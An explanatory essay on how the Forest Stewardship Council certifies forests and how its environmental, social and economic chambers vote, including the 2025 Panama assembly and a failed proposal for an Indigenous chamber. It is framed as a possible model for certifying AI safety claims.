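# Forestry certification chambers as a model for certifying AI safety

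## What a certificate is and how forestry came to have one

A certificate is an independent body's confirmation that a farm, factory or product meets published requirements that a buyer cannot check. Organic farming had used certificates for decades when forestry adopted the idea around 1990. Environmental groups, timber traders and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993, and it now runs the best-known forestry scheme. FSC's members decide its rules by voting in three chambers, which represent environmental, social and economic interests and carry equal weight however many members each has. A body with a similar constitution might check the safety claims of artificial intelligence (AI) developers, which outsiders also cannot easily verify.

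### The parts of a certification scheme

If a furniture company makes a dining table from an oak forest's timber, several parties have to do their work before the table can carry an FSC label.

A standard is a document that sets out what a forest manager must do. FSC's standards all derive from its Principles and Criteria, a single global text for both natural forests and plantations. The text covers national law, workers' contracts, the customary rights of Indigenous peoples, pesticides, harvest rates and conversion, which means clearing natural forest for plantations or other uses.

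Auditors need more exact requirements to assess a particular forest, so a small group in each country, usually two or three experts from each chamber, negotiates detailed indicators for every criterion. FSC's international board gives final approval. In *Forest Stewardship Council indicators* (2016), Karmann, Miettinen and Hontelez, writing as FSC staff, acknowledge that a national group could easily need four years or more. They also acknowledge that the results differed sharply, as with the pesticide rules in the standards for natural forests in Germany and plantations in New Zealand. Members worried that such gaps would lower requirements, and in 2015 FSC completed a common set of generic indicators to reduce the differences.

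Once a standard is in place, the manager of the oak forest applies to a certification body, or certifier, which is a firm separate from FSC. The certifier inspects the forest and its management plan. If they meet the standard, the certifier, rather than FSC, issues a forest management certificate. According to FSC, the certificate lasts five years and the certifier audits the forest every year.

A careless certifier could give certificates to anybody. A higher body therefore checks and licenses certifiers, a process called accreditation. In FSC's system, Assurance Services International (ASI), which FSC created in 2005, does this. Karmann and colleagues describe ASI as a subsidiary that FSC fully owns but that acts independently. The certifiers therefore own no part of the body that licenses them.

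Before it becomes a table, the oak passes through a sawmill, perhaps a timber merchant, and then the furniture factory, and somebody could mix in wood from elsewhere at any of these points. Each company therefore needs a chain-of-custody certificate, for which a certifier checks how the company tracks certified material. Only certified companies may make FSC claims about their goods, so if the sawmill has no certificate, the factory cannot make an FSC claim about the table, even if the forest is certified.

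The last part is the claim that the holder may make, which is narrower than many shoppers probably suppose. Chain-of-custody rules also admit reclaimed material and wood from sources that FSC treats as controlled risks, so a labelled table need not consist entirely of timber from certified forests. The label is also not a guarantee of sustainability. Meidinger (1999), in *"Private" Environmental Regulation, Human Rights, and Community*, reports that FSC first meant to certify "sustainably managed" forests but retreated to "well-managed" ones. It feared for its credibility if some certified forests proved unsustainable decades later, which an audit of current management cannot rule out.

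### Boycotts, a failed treaty and a meeting in Toronto

Forestry already had plenty of rules when certification arrived. Governments had run forest reserves and forest services for a century or more, and foresters in much of tropical Africa and Asia had once worked to proper management plans. In *Some notes on the early years of FSC*, Synnott (2005) recalls how this system broke down after the Second World War, as demand and heavy machinery grew and governments could no longer enforce their own regulations. Synnott worked in tropical forestry for some thirty years before becoming FSC's first director, and took part in many of the events that led to FSC. The bleakest evidence Synnott cites is a survey of tropical member countries commissioned in 1988 by the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), whose members are the governments of producing and consuming countries. The surveyors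 judged the area under deliberate, sustainable timber management to be "on a world scale, negligible".

Campaigners began to put pressure on retailers. In 1987 Friends of the Earth in Britain published a *Good Wood Guide* that sorted hundreds of dealers and retailers by their use of tropical timber, and listed Harrods and the home-improvement chain B&Q among those contributing to rainforest destruction. The group also awarded a Seal of Approval, which many recipients earned just by not selling tropical wood. It had no criteria for judging whether the temperate wood they sold instead came from better forests, and it dropped the seal in 1990. Synnott concludes that a single campaigning group, relying on its own sources and policies, could not reliably identify good forests.

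Several other groups promoted boycotts of tropical timber, and by 1990 the European Parliament was debating limits on the trade. A boycott treats careful and reckless loggers alike, so WWF, the large conservation organisation, opposed a general one. FSC's *Our History*, on its American site, adds that boycotts lowered the value of forest land. An owner who cannot sell timber has less reason to keep the trees and may prefer to use the land for cattle or crops.

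Manufacturers had meanwhile responded to the campaigns with their own labels claiming that their wood came from sustainable sources, but few people believed the claims. In May 1990, B&Q decided to remove every such label from its timber products until a single credible one existed.

An intergovernmental body was the obvious choice to create a credible label, and campaigners tried that first. Friends of the Earth, with Synnott's help, drafted a proposal for ITTO to study the labelling of timber from well-managed forests, and the British delegation submitted it in November 1989. Malaysia strongly opposed it, supported by Indonesia and Cameroon. According to Meidinger, some members suspected that it was a disguised boycott. The British delegation then removed every mention of certification and labelling from the study's stated objectives and gave it a blander title. ITTO later commissioned several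 more reports but made no definite decision.

Governments did no better at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, where they agreed on a non-binding statement on forests but no forest convention. Lipschutz argues in *Why Is There No International Forestry Law?* that lack of effort was not the cause. National forestry programmes began as a way to conserve timber supplies, and strong domestic interests grew up around them.

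The dates suggest that FSC's origins predate the 1992 Rio summit, although *Our History*, published by FSC, presents the organisation as a response to it. The Woodworkers Alliance for Rainforest Protection, a group of mostly small North American furniture makers uneasy about the origin of their hardwoods, set up a working group on certification in November 1990. Seventeen people met in San Francisco the following April to sketch a body that would oversee certifiers. In March 1992, three months before the summit opened, forty-three met in Washington and elected an interim board. These people had already convinced themselves of the case after watching ITTO, and Rio strengthened it.

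The founding assembly met in Toronto in October 1993. Synnott counts 134 invited people from 24 countries, while FSC gives 130 delegates from 26. A German group, Rettet den Regenwald, had circulated a paper predicting failure and warning that the timber industry would gain a "green veneer". Many social and environmental groups then objected to giving a vote to anyone with a commercial interest in timber, including B&Q, whose representative sat on the interim board. The opposition shrank during the meeting. Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea found that they did not oppose all logging in tropical forests, and some of the social groups accepted that committed traders could be useful. The remaining objectors abstained but did not walk out.

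The assembly also had to choose a legal form. On a lawyer's advice, the interim board had recommended a foundation with no members, partly because general assemblies are expensive and partly because one interest group might take over a membership body. The delegates would not accept an organisation in which they had no future voice, and they voted by a large majority for an association of members, with the support of the whole interim board. Chambers were meant to prevent a takeover by giving each interest a fixed share of the vote, however many members joined. Anyone could join. Synnott calls the choice of an association probably the assembly's most important decision, but says it also made FSC's daily work immensely complicated.

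FSC got some of its early money from Austria. Austria had passed a law in 1992 that required labels on tropical timber and had raised the tariff on it by 70 per cent. Indonesia and Malaysia protested under world trade rules, and Austria backed down the next year. It still had a budget for the original plan, and WWF persuaded it to give part of that money to FSC, which opened an office in Oaxaca, Mexico, in August 1994.

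Certifiers had started work well before FSC began supervising them. The Rainforest Alliance, a New York group, had classified the state plantations of Java as well managed in 1990, using three short criteria of its own, and Synnott writes that the decision later caused some grief. FSC's staff spent much of 1995 examining the Rainforest Alliance and three other certifiers, and visited most of the forests they had certified. FSC accredited all four on 21 February 1996, and the first labelled product to reach the shops was a wooden spatula.

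### The size of the system

According to FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), 1,678 forest management certificates covered 171.4 million hectares at the end of 2025, and another 68,037 certificates covered the chain of custody. FSC had over 1,200 members in more than 90 countries. A later, undated count in FSC's *Facts & Figures* gives 173 million hectares and 1,165 members in 89 countries. In 2016, Karmann and colleagues reported certified forests in about 80 countries.

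Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* gives the world's forest area as 4.06 billion hectares, so FSC's share is about 4 per cent. Its main rival, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), covers more. FSC's area passed 200 million hectares in 2021, then fell by about 60 million when certification in Russia ended after the invasion of Ukraine.

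The scheme began with worry about rainforests, but tropical forests make up only 13.5 million hectares of the certified area, or about 8 per cent. Europe has the largest certified area (Bhattacharjee, 2026, *Reflections on 2025 and looking to the year ahead*), while about half of the chain-of-custody certificates belong to companies in Asia and the Pacific. The oak may well grow on one continent and be made into a table on another, and a customer in the shop cannot trace it.

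### Why sellers want a strict label and an easy audit

A label is worth money to a seller only while buyers believe in it. Surveys from FSC's early years suggest that many buyers cared about environmental claims. *Wood in Our Future* (National Academies, 1997) cites a 1992 survey in which 73 per cent of respondents said such claims influenced their purchases at least sometimes. People tend to present themselves favourably in surveys, so B&Q's conduct is better evidence, because the retailer had money at stake and preferred no label to a doubtful one.

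The same seller has a reason to want the label to be cheap to earn. A strict standard costs money because it requires leaving trees standing and giving up pesticides. Shoppers cannot tell whether the audit behind a table was rigorous or lax, so a company does best if the label keeps its reputation for strictness while its own audit is easy. Every company has this incentive, and if enough of them get easy audits, the label loses its reputation, which hurts all of them, including the honest ones.

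This leaves room for capture, in which a rule-making or auditing body comes under the control of the interests it exists to restrain. Capture can happen without bribery. Companies might fill the seats on the committee that drafts the standard, or a certifier might go easy on a client for fear of losing it. Companies can also threaten to leave, which carries weight because a voluntary scheme cannot compel them to stay. Karmann and colleagues cite research on plantation companies in New Zealand, which negotiated with FSC over exemptions from its pesticide rules. Companies that engaged more deeply in the negotiations were more likely to give up their certificates if they did not get the exemption.

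A standards body can make concessions to industry without being captured by it. A standard so strict that no company will accept it protects no forest, which is largely why FSC's founders chose to work with large commercial operations. From outside, a sensible compromise can look like the work of a captured committee. To tell them apart, one has to know who made the decision, by what rule, and who could have blocked it, all of which depend on FSC's system of chambers.

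### From forests to AI

Buyers and the public can inspect an AI model no better than they can inspect a distant forest, and the model's developer has the same mixed motives as the owner of the oak wood. A certificate could cover the model itself, based on tests of its behaviour, or a product built on the model, such as a medical chatbot, in the setting where people use it. It could also cover only the developer's management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks. In 1999 Meidinger made a similar distinction between FSC, which sets requirements for the forest, and the ISO 14000 standards of the International Organization for Standardization, which require a firm to have a system for managing its environmental effects but not to reach any particular level of performance.

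Outside auditors have already begun to examine AI companies. Could a body governed like FSC, with fixed shares of the vote for interest groups that distrust one another, certify AI safety in any of these senses, and would its certificate be credible?

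## How the Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers vote

FSC's members take its most important decisions at the General Assembly, a meeting of the whole membership held at least once every three years. They vote on motions, which are written proposals to change FSC's statutes, its Principles and Criteria or its policies. Successful motions now carry more force than they did in 2014. Under the protocol for that year's assembly (FSC, 2014), a policy motion was only an initiative, and the board had to set out how it would respond. By the 2025 assembly, which had new rules of procedure (FSC, 2025), the statutes barred the board and staff from modifying any motion that members had accepted.

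### The rule

FSC's *Statuts* (2025), the French text of the statutes, which members last amended in October 2025, gives the environmental, social and economic chambers a third of the vote each. Each chamber has a northern and a southern sub-chamber, for members from richer and poorer countries respectively, and each sub-chamber holds half of its chamber's vote, or a sixth of the total. Members share their sub-chamber's vote, so a new member slightly reduces the weight of the others in that sub-chamber and does not affect the other five.

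According to FSC's *Governance* page, organisations hold 90 per cent of the vote in each sub-chamber and individuals hold 10 per cent. The statutes instead cap individuals' combined share at 10 per cent. The difference matters only where there are very few individuals. In a sub-chamber with 20 organisations and one individual, a fixed 10 per cent would give that person 1.67 per cent of all the votes in FSC, more than twice the weight of any one organisation there. A cap would prevent this. The calculations below use the 90/10 split.

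A motion passes if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber take part in the vote.
2. More than half of the vote in each chamber is in favour.
3. At least two thirds of the vote overall is in favour.

Abstentions count towards the quorum, which is the first condition, but not towards the other two. A chamber cannot block a motion by not taking part. If a vote falls short of the quorum, FSC can extend the voting period, and the statutes require a second ballot within two months, which has no quorum requirement.

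FSC calls the result a consensus. Its page *Voting at the GA 2025* defines consensus as "the absence of sustained opposition", which does not require unanimity. In practice, FSC treats opposition as sustained if it exceeds a third of the whole vote or reaches half of any chamber.

### What it takes to pass or block a motion

If 60 per cent of each chamber supports a motion, it has a majority in every chamber but fails because overall support is also 60 per cent, short of the required two-thirds. If the environmental and social chambers are unanimous and 45 per cent of the economic chamber agrees with them, overall support is (100 + 100 + 45) / 3, or 81.7 per cent, but the motion still fails because it lacks a majority in the economic chamber. If a motion only just wins a majority in one chamber, support in the other two must average almost 75 per cent for it to pass.

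| Environmental (%) | Social (%) | Economic (%) | Overall (%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | Fails: less than two thirds overall |
| 100 | 100 | 45 | 81.7 | Fails: no economic majority |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 66.7 | Fails: no economic majority |
| 75 | 75 | 51 | 67.0 | Passes |
| 67 | 67 | 67 | 67.0 | Passes |

Blocking a motion is much easier than passing one. A motion has no majority in a chamber if half of the chamber's vote goes against it, so one united sub-chamber, with 16.7 per cent of all votes, can stop a motion that the other five support unanimously. The organisations in a sub-chamber hold only 45 per cent of their chamber's vote, so to block a motion they would need another 5 per cent from individuals or from the other sub-chamber.

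Sub-chambers are seldom that united. Synnott writes that FSC could not expect unity in any chamber or sub-chamber, because each included organisations with different policies. But opponents from both sub-chambers can block a motion together. If 70 per cent of the northern half of a chamber and 30 per cent of the southern half vote against a motion, they make up half of the chamber's vote, and the motion fails.

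### Who gets into which chamber

The weight of a single vote depends on how many members share the sub-chamber. Organisations in a sub-chamber hold 15 per cent of FSC's total vote between them, so one organisation among 100 has 0.15 per cent and one among 20 has 0.75 per cent. Weight also depends on turnout, because FSC calculates it from the votes cast. If only 60 of the 100 organisations vote, each counts for 0.25 per cent.

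In practice, members' votes have differed greatly in weight. According to Meidinger, the economic chamber had 124 members in September 1999, the environmental chamber 137 and the social chamber 52. Fourteen of the social members came from the South, and 96 of the environmental members came from the North. Each of these two groups held a sixth of the vote, so, leaving aside the split between organisations and individuals, one southern social member's vote counted for about as much as those of seven northern environmental members.

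An interest group cannot gain voting weight against the other chambers by signing up more members, since a thousand new timber companies would still share the economic chamber's third of the vote. New members can shift the balance within a sub-chamber, though, so a group that wanted to manipulate FSC's decisions and could choose its chamber would gain most by joining a small one. If 20 allied organisations joined a sub-chamber that had 20, they would hold half of its organisational vote, or 7.5 per cent of FSC's total. If they joined one that had 100, they would hold 2.5 per cent of the total.

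The main protection is control over who may join. Under the statutes, an applicant needs letters of support from two members, at least one of whom should belong to the chamber the applicant wants to join. Organisations must disclose information about their funding and activities, and those applying to the economic chamber must also name their parent company. The board decides on applications and publishes new ones at least every six months. Members then have six months to object in writing, with the backing of at least two members, and the General Assembly votes on any disputed case. Meidinger observed in 1999 that FSC itself selects the members who represent each interest. This is probably unavoidable in a private body, but it means the board's judgement helps determine who can vote.

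Loggers, manufacturers and retailers belong to the economic chamber, as do consultancies, trade associations, state-owned enterprises and certifiers. The other two chambers admit only non-profit organisations and individuals. Researchers may belong to any of the three, depending on whether their main interest is trade, social questions or conservation. Indigenous and community organisations may fit any of them too. The line between North and South can also be unclear. In doubtful cases the board considers, among other things, where an organisation is incorporated, so the southern subsidiary of a northern company might count as southern.

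A member who cannot attend may authorise another member to vote as a proxy. One member may represent up to five organisations and any number of individuals, from any chamber, so a timber company could in principle cast an environmental group's vote. In a sub-chamber of 20 organisations, one that held proxies for five others would control 4.5 per cent of all the votes in FSC. The unlimited proxies for individuals matter less, because all the individuals in FSC together have only a tenth of the vote. FSC can help pay for members who cannot afford to attend, with priority for those from the South, and members can now vote online.

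A board of twelve governs FSC between assemblies, with two seats for each sub-chamber. Members elect directors for four years, and one director from each sub-chamber stands down every two years. Nobody may serve more than two terms in a row. Directors put forward the views of their sub-chamber in debate but should decide in the interest of FSC as a whole. Certifiers, government-controlled bodies and trade associations may join the economic chamber but may not have representatives on the board. Certifiers are presumably excluded because FSC's requirements bind them and its subsidiary licenses them.

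### From two chambers to three

FSC adopted the equal thirds after its founding. In Synnott's account, the founding assembly set up an economic chamber with 25 per cent of the vote and a combined social and environmental chamber with 75 per cent. Synnott doubts that anyone thought this arbitrary arrangement was perfect or permanent, and expected FSC to even out the weights once it had earned its members' trust.

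Meidinger confirms the percentages and dates the change to 1996, but gives a less flattering reason for it: considerable criticism from industrial and commercial interests. The two explanations are compatible, as companies would hardly have trusted a body in which they could always be outvoted. A policy paper by FSC (1999) supports the date, recording that FSC revised its statutes and by-laws to carry out decisions of the June 1996 assembly, though it did not register the new versions in Mexico until March 1999. The board changed more slowly, and Meidinger still counted only two economic directors out of nine in 1999.

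Under the early *Forest Stewardship Council Statutes*, a motion needed 66 per cent of the voting power, with no separate test for each chamber. The economic chamber held 25 per cent, so it could not block a motion without allies. The combined chamber could pass a motion without any business votes if 88 per cent of its own vote was in favour.

When each chamber first held a third of the vote, two united chambers could pass a motion over the third's opposition, because their combined 66.7 per cent just met the early threshold. Meidinger described the rule in 1999 as requiring at least two chambers to concur. By the 2014 assembly, FSC also required a majority in every chamber, which gave each one a veto. Companies, which had earlier held a quarter of the vote and no veto, by then had a third of the vote and could block a motion on their own.

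The 1996 assembly was also the first at which FSC's members met to govern it, and Synnott writes that strong disagreements, and uncertainty about how to run the meeting, almost caused a "meltdown". Staff of the accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand observed the assembly to gather material for the design of the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries. They recommended avoiding what they saw as FSC's weaknesses, and the new body had no voting membership. Synnott, who is defending a system he helped to build, still thinks FSC was right to have voting members. In his view, they brought expertise that no consultant could have matched, and the support of so many different organisations gave FSC a credibility that no other forestry scheme had.

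### The Panama assembly

FSC's tenth General Assembly took place in Panama City from 26 to 31 October 2025. Members voted through an app, in the hall or from home, whereas in 2014 they had held up coloured cards and used written ballots for close results. *2025 FSC General Assembly in Panama* (Robinson, 2025), written by the head of the British certifier Soil Association Certification, reports that members had submitted 42 motions, of which 16 passed, 20 failed and 6 never came to a vote, partly for lack of time. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* also lists 42 motions in all. Members therefore voted on 36 motions and passed 44 per cent of them. One version of FSC's own summary gives the number voted on as 36, but another gives it as 42.

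Most of the successful motions concerned either forests and the market for certified products or FSC's own administration. In the first group, members voted to strengthen the protection of forests with high conservation value, certify restoration, develop markets for communities and smallholders in tropical countries, and seek more recognition for FSC certificates in government regulation. They also voted to simplify FSC's requirements and make certification easier for people who manage woodland mainly for purposes other than timber, which Robinson describes as an attempt to turn FSC into a credible tool for tackling climate change. The administrative motions included a stronger code of conduct, updated terminology and formal rules for virtual assemblies.

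Many of the failed motions would have changed how FSC runs itself or how others check its work. Members rejected a review of its governance, an independent review of its operating systems, an ombudsman for certificate holders and more FSC control over the entities it creates. They also rejected two motions on audit quality and one on the scheme for readmitting companies that had destroyed forest. Judging by the titles, members agreed more easily on what FSC should promote than on who should have power within it.

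FSC publishes the results of motions but reserves the details of each one for its members. The public list gives no votes by chamber, so an outsider cannot tell whether a motion narrowly missed two thirds or had the backing of two chambers and failed in the third. This is a serious gap in a system that depends on balance between chambers, because anyone who suspects that one interest has captured FSC would want these figures.

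Motion 01, which would have adjusted the voting percentages of individual and organisational members, failed, so the 90/10 split stands. Changing the split would have shifted power within every sub-chamber but left each chamber with a third of the total vote. It would have needed a majority in each chamber, including votes from members who stood to lose power.

Motion 03, on the criteria for assigning new members to chambers, passed. Under the statutes as amended that month, the board must follow a protocol with guidelines for deciding which chamber an applicant belongs in. The applicant must act in line with FSC's mission, show interest and expertise in the chamber's field, and commit to contributing to its aims. This is better than leaving the decision entirely to the board, but the guidelines are loose. For example, they don't limit how much of a social or environmental group's income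 may come from the timber industry. A strict board could use the funding information it already sees.

The order of business also affected the results. Motions to change the statutes came first, and members ranked the rest in a survey beforehand. FSC did not weight the survey answers by chamber, because it had designed the weights for votes on motions. A large chamber could therefore have more say than a small one over which motions the assembly considered. Six motions lapsed because the assembly did not reach them, including Motion 12, which aimed to strengthen collaboration between chambers.

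A proposal that fails at one FSC assembly may pass at the next. *Motions Outcome*, FSC's list from the previous round of motions, includes failed proposals for a system of virtual assemblies, for tracking volumes of certified material and for a broader approach to woodland landscapes. Motions with similar aims to all three passed in Panama, but a motion to develop FSC's network in the global South failed in both rounds. A good idea may therefore take two assemblies to pass, and assemblies are usually three years apart. That pace is tolerable in forestry, where trees take decades to grow, but would be slow in most other fields.

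### Silos

Some members who went to Panama were unhappy with the system itself. FSC Africa published remarks by African delegates, including Vincent Istace, head of sustainability at the agribusiness company Olam Agri. He called the three chambers a visionary idea that ensured fairness in theory, but said that "in practice, they have become silos." He also complained that the Congo Basin has 7 million of the world's 160 million certified hectares and only a fraction of the votes, despite its importance to the world's ecology and the people who live there.

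The figures support Istace's argument less than he suggests. They put the Congo Basin at about 4.4 per cent of the certified area, so voting by hectares would give it very little weight and would favour Europe. The South does far better under the present rule, which gives it half the votes although little of the certified area is tropical. But Central African members share the southern sub-chambers with members from all the other poorer countries, and their weight depends on how many of them join. Istace's better argument is that neither hectares nor membership reflects how much a region has at stake. It is not clear what formula would, and whoever wrote it would have a good deal of power.

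Babatunde Olarewaju, who was attending an assembly for the first time, objected to the easy rejection of several motions, including Motion 01. He wanted members to improve motions instead of "rejecting good intentions on the basis of easily fixable technicalities". The 2025 rules made this difficult. Each chamber could select only one motion for amendment during the week, and any new text needed the support of at least ten members from every chamber. In 2014, by contrast, proposers could revise their motions until the evening before the debate. The tighter rules give members time to understand what they are voting on and ensure that new text has some support in every chamber, but a sound proposal with a badly drafted clause may have to wait three years.

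Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting in Bali* reports that commentators from both industry and civil society say the wood industry tends to organise and veto the most vital rule changes. FSC responds that its chamber structure is designed to prevent any single interest group from dominating policy decisions.

The voting rule supports FSC if dominating means pushing through new rules, because the economic chamber has a third of the vote and can pass nothing without majorities in the other two. If dominating also includes blocking new rules, Earthsight's critics have a point, because half of one chamber is enough to do so. Environmental and social members have the same veto and can use it to stop companies from weakening a standard. The rule therefore favours members who are content with the existing requirements, since they can simply vote no, and gives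 those who want change a reason to negotiate with other chambers.

The need for a majority in every chamber makes the FSC's requirements hard to weaken, which is reasonable if they were strict to begin with. It works poorly for people who believe the original agreement left them out, because they need that same majority to change the rule under which they keep losing. In Panama, Motion 05, which would have created a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples, failed because it did not win a majority in every chamber.

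## Indigenous peoples: Canada's fourth chamber and the international proposal

Motion 05 would have given Indigenous members of FSC worldwide their own chamber, which they already have in Canada. FSC as a whole has three chambers, while FSC Canada has four with equal weight. FSC Canada's *Key Benefits for Indigenous Communities* (2025) describes the four-chamber structure in a way that can give the impression that it applies throughout FSC.

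Internationally, Indigenous members of FSC usually sit in the social chamber, according to the research review *Forest Certification in Boreal Forests* (McDermott, Elbakidze and colleagues, 2023). There they share a third of the total vote with trade unions and other social organisations. If they held, say, a fifth of the chamber's vote, they would have 6.7 per cent of all FSC votes and would need another 30 per cent of the chamber's vote to block a motion.

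Indigenous peoples also have an advisory body, the Permanent Indigenous Peoples Committee, which FSC set up in 2013 after a motion at the 2011 assembly. It has ten members, one for each of ten sub-regions, so a single person represents the whole of Asia. According to the FSC Indigenous Foundation, a sister organisation, the board must ask for the committee's advice on Indigenous matters, and the committee may also give advice unasked. FSC's *Indigenous Peoples* (2017) described the committee's purpose as ensuring "fair and equal representation". That description is generous, because the committee has no vote at the General Assembly and the board does not have to follow its advice.

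### Two countries with a fourth chamber

FSC Canada has had a fourth chamber since its inception, according to Pamela Perreault, a member of Garden River First Nation who coordinated its Aboriginal initiatives and testified to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In July 2023 it renamed the Aboriginal Chamber the Indigenous Chamber (FSC Canada, 2023). Each chamber has two of the eight seats on FSC Canada's board. On one list of directors, both Indigenous directors belonged to FSC as individuals, while five of the other six represented a company, a union or a conservation group.

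That difference matters because a First Nation has its own government and may not want to be one member among many in somebody else's association. An Indigenous chamber gives a vote to the Indigenous people and organisations that join, but it cannot represent nations that stay out. Perreault told the committee that FSC does not and cannot claim to represent Indigenous peoples' voices or aspirations.

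FSC Canada says that Canada is one of two countries with an Indigenous chamber, and Rehnström (2017), writing for FSC Denmark, also counted two. FSC Canada doesn't name the other, but it is almost certainly New Zealand. The group that wrote New Zealand's plantation standard (FSC, 2023) had economic, environmental, social and Māori chambers with two votes each. The Māori Chamber was supposed to have two representatives, but the standard names only one, George Asher of the Lake Taupo Forest Trust. Reserved seats are useful only if people have time to fill them, and the New Zealand group met in person eighteen times.

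FSC Canada credits its Indigenous Chamber with directing how the national standard treats Indigenous values, and with a large part in creating the international committee and the FSC Indigenous Foundation. But every national standard has to follow FSC's global Principles and Criteria, and when members vote on those, Indigenous Canadians sit in one of the three ordinary chambers.

### The right to refuse

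Indigenous peoples can have two kinds of power in FSC, a vote on the rules and the right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), which lets them agree or refuse before an activity affects their lands. FPIC comes from Principle 3 of FSC's global text, which requires forest managers to identify and uphold the legal and customary rights of Indigenous peoples affected by their management. FSC Canada explains that "free" means without coercion, manipulation or intimidation, "prior" means well before the work begins, and "informed" means that the community has all the relevant information in a form that respects its language and culture. The community may also withdraw its consent later.

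A community has this right of consent whether or not any of its people have joined FSC. The right applies to one forest, where no FSC member can outvote the community. A chamber's vote applies to every certified forest, but the other chambers can defeat its proposals. A nation with a right of consent but few votes depends on other members to keep that right in the standard. If it had the votes but no right of consent, a company could log its hunting grounds under rules the nation had helped to write.

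The two meet when FSC decides what consent requires in practice. The working group for the second version of FSC's consent guideline had one member from each sub-chamber and a non-voting seat for the certifiers. Two of the six sub-chamber members worked for forestry companies, Rayonier Advanced Materials and Forestal Arauco. Only one of the six sat on the Permanent Indigenous Peoples Committee. Including companies is reasonable because they have to be able to carry out the guideline, but on this question Indigenous peoples are more than one interest within the social chamber.

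The right of consent also depends on the certificate. If a community refuses, the company must change its plans or risk losing its certificate, but the government that licensed the logging may still allow it. McDermott and colleagues describe research by Teitelbaum and Wyatt on this "regulatory gap" in Canada, where FSC requires consent but governments only consult. In one case, an FSC certification decision set off a dispute between a forestry company and the James Bay Cree. The certifier had no means of settling the dispute, which ended only after high-level negotiations involving government.

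### What an auditor can check

An auditor can measure stumps and stream buffers but cannot observe consent in the same way, and has to piece together what happened from documents and conversations. The Canadian standard helps by dividing Principle 3 into six criteria and 17 indicators. Perreault singled out indicator 3.2.4 as the most explicit about consent. Before any work that affects a community's rights, the company must go through a process in which it:

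- assesses the forest's economic, social and environmental values together with the community;
- documents the community's goals and aspirations;
- agrees with the community on a way to resolve disputes;
- supports discussion of the community's rights and responsibilities;
- tells the community that it may withhold or modify its consent as far as necessary to protect its rights;
- leaves the community free to decide without coercion, manipulation or intimidation.

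Letters, maps and minutes can show that a company did most of this, but they are poorer evidence of whether people felt free to refuse. A company may also complete every step without reaching an agreement, and the auditor must then decide whether unfinished negotiations are good enough.

Teitelbaum and Wyatt (2013), whose work McDermott and colleagues summarise, reviewed Canadian audit reports and studied one audit in depth. They found that auditors tended to record minor non-conformances, which a company can correct later while keeping its certificate, and to accept evidence of "work in progress" in place of compliance. Auditors did notice problems under Principle 3 but treated them as fixable. A 2010 study by Masters and colleagues found that the principle attracted the second-largest number of mandatory correction requests among FSC's ten principles.

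The argument for this leniency is fair. Negotiations over land can take many years, and a company cannot make a First Nation finish them in time for an audit. Failing every company without a signed agreement would punish those negotiating in good faith. But an auditor who accepts progress year after year, with no deadline for agreement, has in effect replaced consent with consultation.

Perreault said that FSC Canada had deliberately written a standard that expects a lot but prescribes little, to leave room for innovation and for companies and communities to build relationships. This probably suits communities that want very different things from a company. It also leaves much to each auditor's judgment. François Dufresne, president of FSC Canada, acknowledged that the implementation and assessment of the right to consent had been "inconsistent within Canada", even though FSC's standards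 had included it since 1994.

FSC has tried to reduce the inconsistency with guidance. It published its first consent guideline in 2012 and tested it in 14 places around the world when revising it. FSC Canada released draft guidance for public review in December 2017. Members have been less willing to change the audits. In the round of motions before Panama, they rejected Motion 27/2020, which proposed more frequent checks on Principle 3 and better-qualified auditors.

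### How Motion 05 returned to the agenda and failed

Members had proposed an international Indigenous chamber before, in Motion 3 of 2017, but the motion did not lead to one. Rehnström reports that Bradley Young supported the idea at that year's assembly in Vancouver, drawing on his experience of Canada's fourth chamber.

According to FSC's *Mociones en la AG 2025* (2025), every motion at the 2025 assembly needed a seconder from each of the two chambers the proposer did not belong to. Motion 05, "Establish a Fourth Indigenous Chamber", must therefore have had at least one supporter in all three chambers, including the economic one.

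Motion 05 was then taken off the agenda. Outsiders cannot see why, because FSC limits discussion of motions to its members. Putting it back required a rule change, because FSC's procedure for the assembly barred new motions during the week. FSC's *Amendments to Section 5.2 of the Rules of Procedure* (2025) proposed an exception for Motion 05 only. According to the text, members had approved the rules in a ballot that closed on 15 October, so the exception must have been drafted in the eleven days before the assembly opened or during the assembly.

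Members evidently accepted the exception, then rejected Motion 05. The motion appears on FSC's full list, but not among those FSC lists as passed or as never reaching a vote, so it was neither withdrawn nor dropped for lack of time.

Supporters made most of the public arguments. Babatunde Olarewaju, whose complaints about the assembly FSC Africa published, strongly criticised the process that had removed the motion and wanted the board to be "fully accountable" for the integrity of the procedures. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, who chairs the FSC Indigenous Foundation and comes from a nomadic cattle-herding people, asked FSC to make room for Indigenous peoples at the decision-making table. At another session, she called for stronger Indigenous membership "not as charity, but as justice" (FSC, *Justice not charity*, 2025). The opponents' reasons are harder to find, but some may be inferred from the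 arithmetic.

The table assumes the new chamber would have had the same weight as the others, with northern and southern halves and the same conditions for passing a motion.

| | Three chambers (%) | Four chambers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each chamber's share of all votes | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Half a chamber, enough to block a motion | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| Overall support if one chamber is wholly opposed and the rest are unanimous | 66.7 | 75.0 |
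| Average support needed elsewhere if one chamber is barely in favour | 75.0 | 72.2 |

The existing chambers would have lost a quarter of their weight but little of their power to block motions. Half of the economic chamber could still stop a motion, whatever the chamber's share of the total vote. But every motion would also have needed a majority in the Indigenous chamber. Companies seeking looser pesticide rules would have had to win over Indigenous members. So would environmental groups seeking to keep loggers out of large intact forests, a policy that might restrict an Indigenous-owned timber business. The opposition to Motion 05 may therefore not have come only from industry.

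A small new chamber would also have given each member a large share of the votes. If 20 organisations had joined it, ten from the North and ten from the South, each would have held about 1.1 per cent of FSC's total votes, compared with 0.15 per cent for an organisation that now shares its sub-chamber with 99 others. The board's decisions about who qualified as Indigenous would therefore have mattered a great deal. This is a good reason for careful admission rules but a weaker reason for having no chamber, since FSC already accepts the same problem in its smaller sub-chambers.

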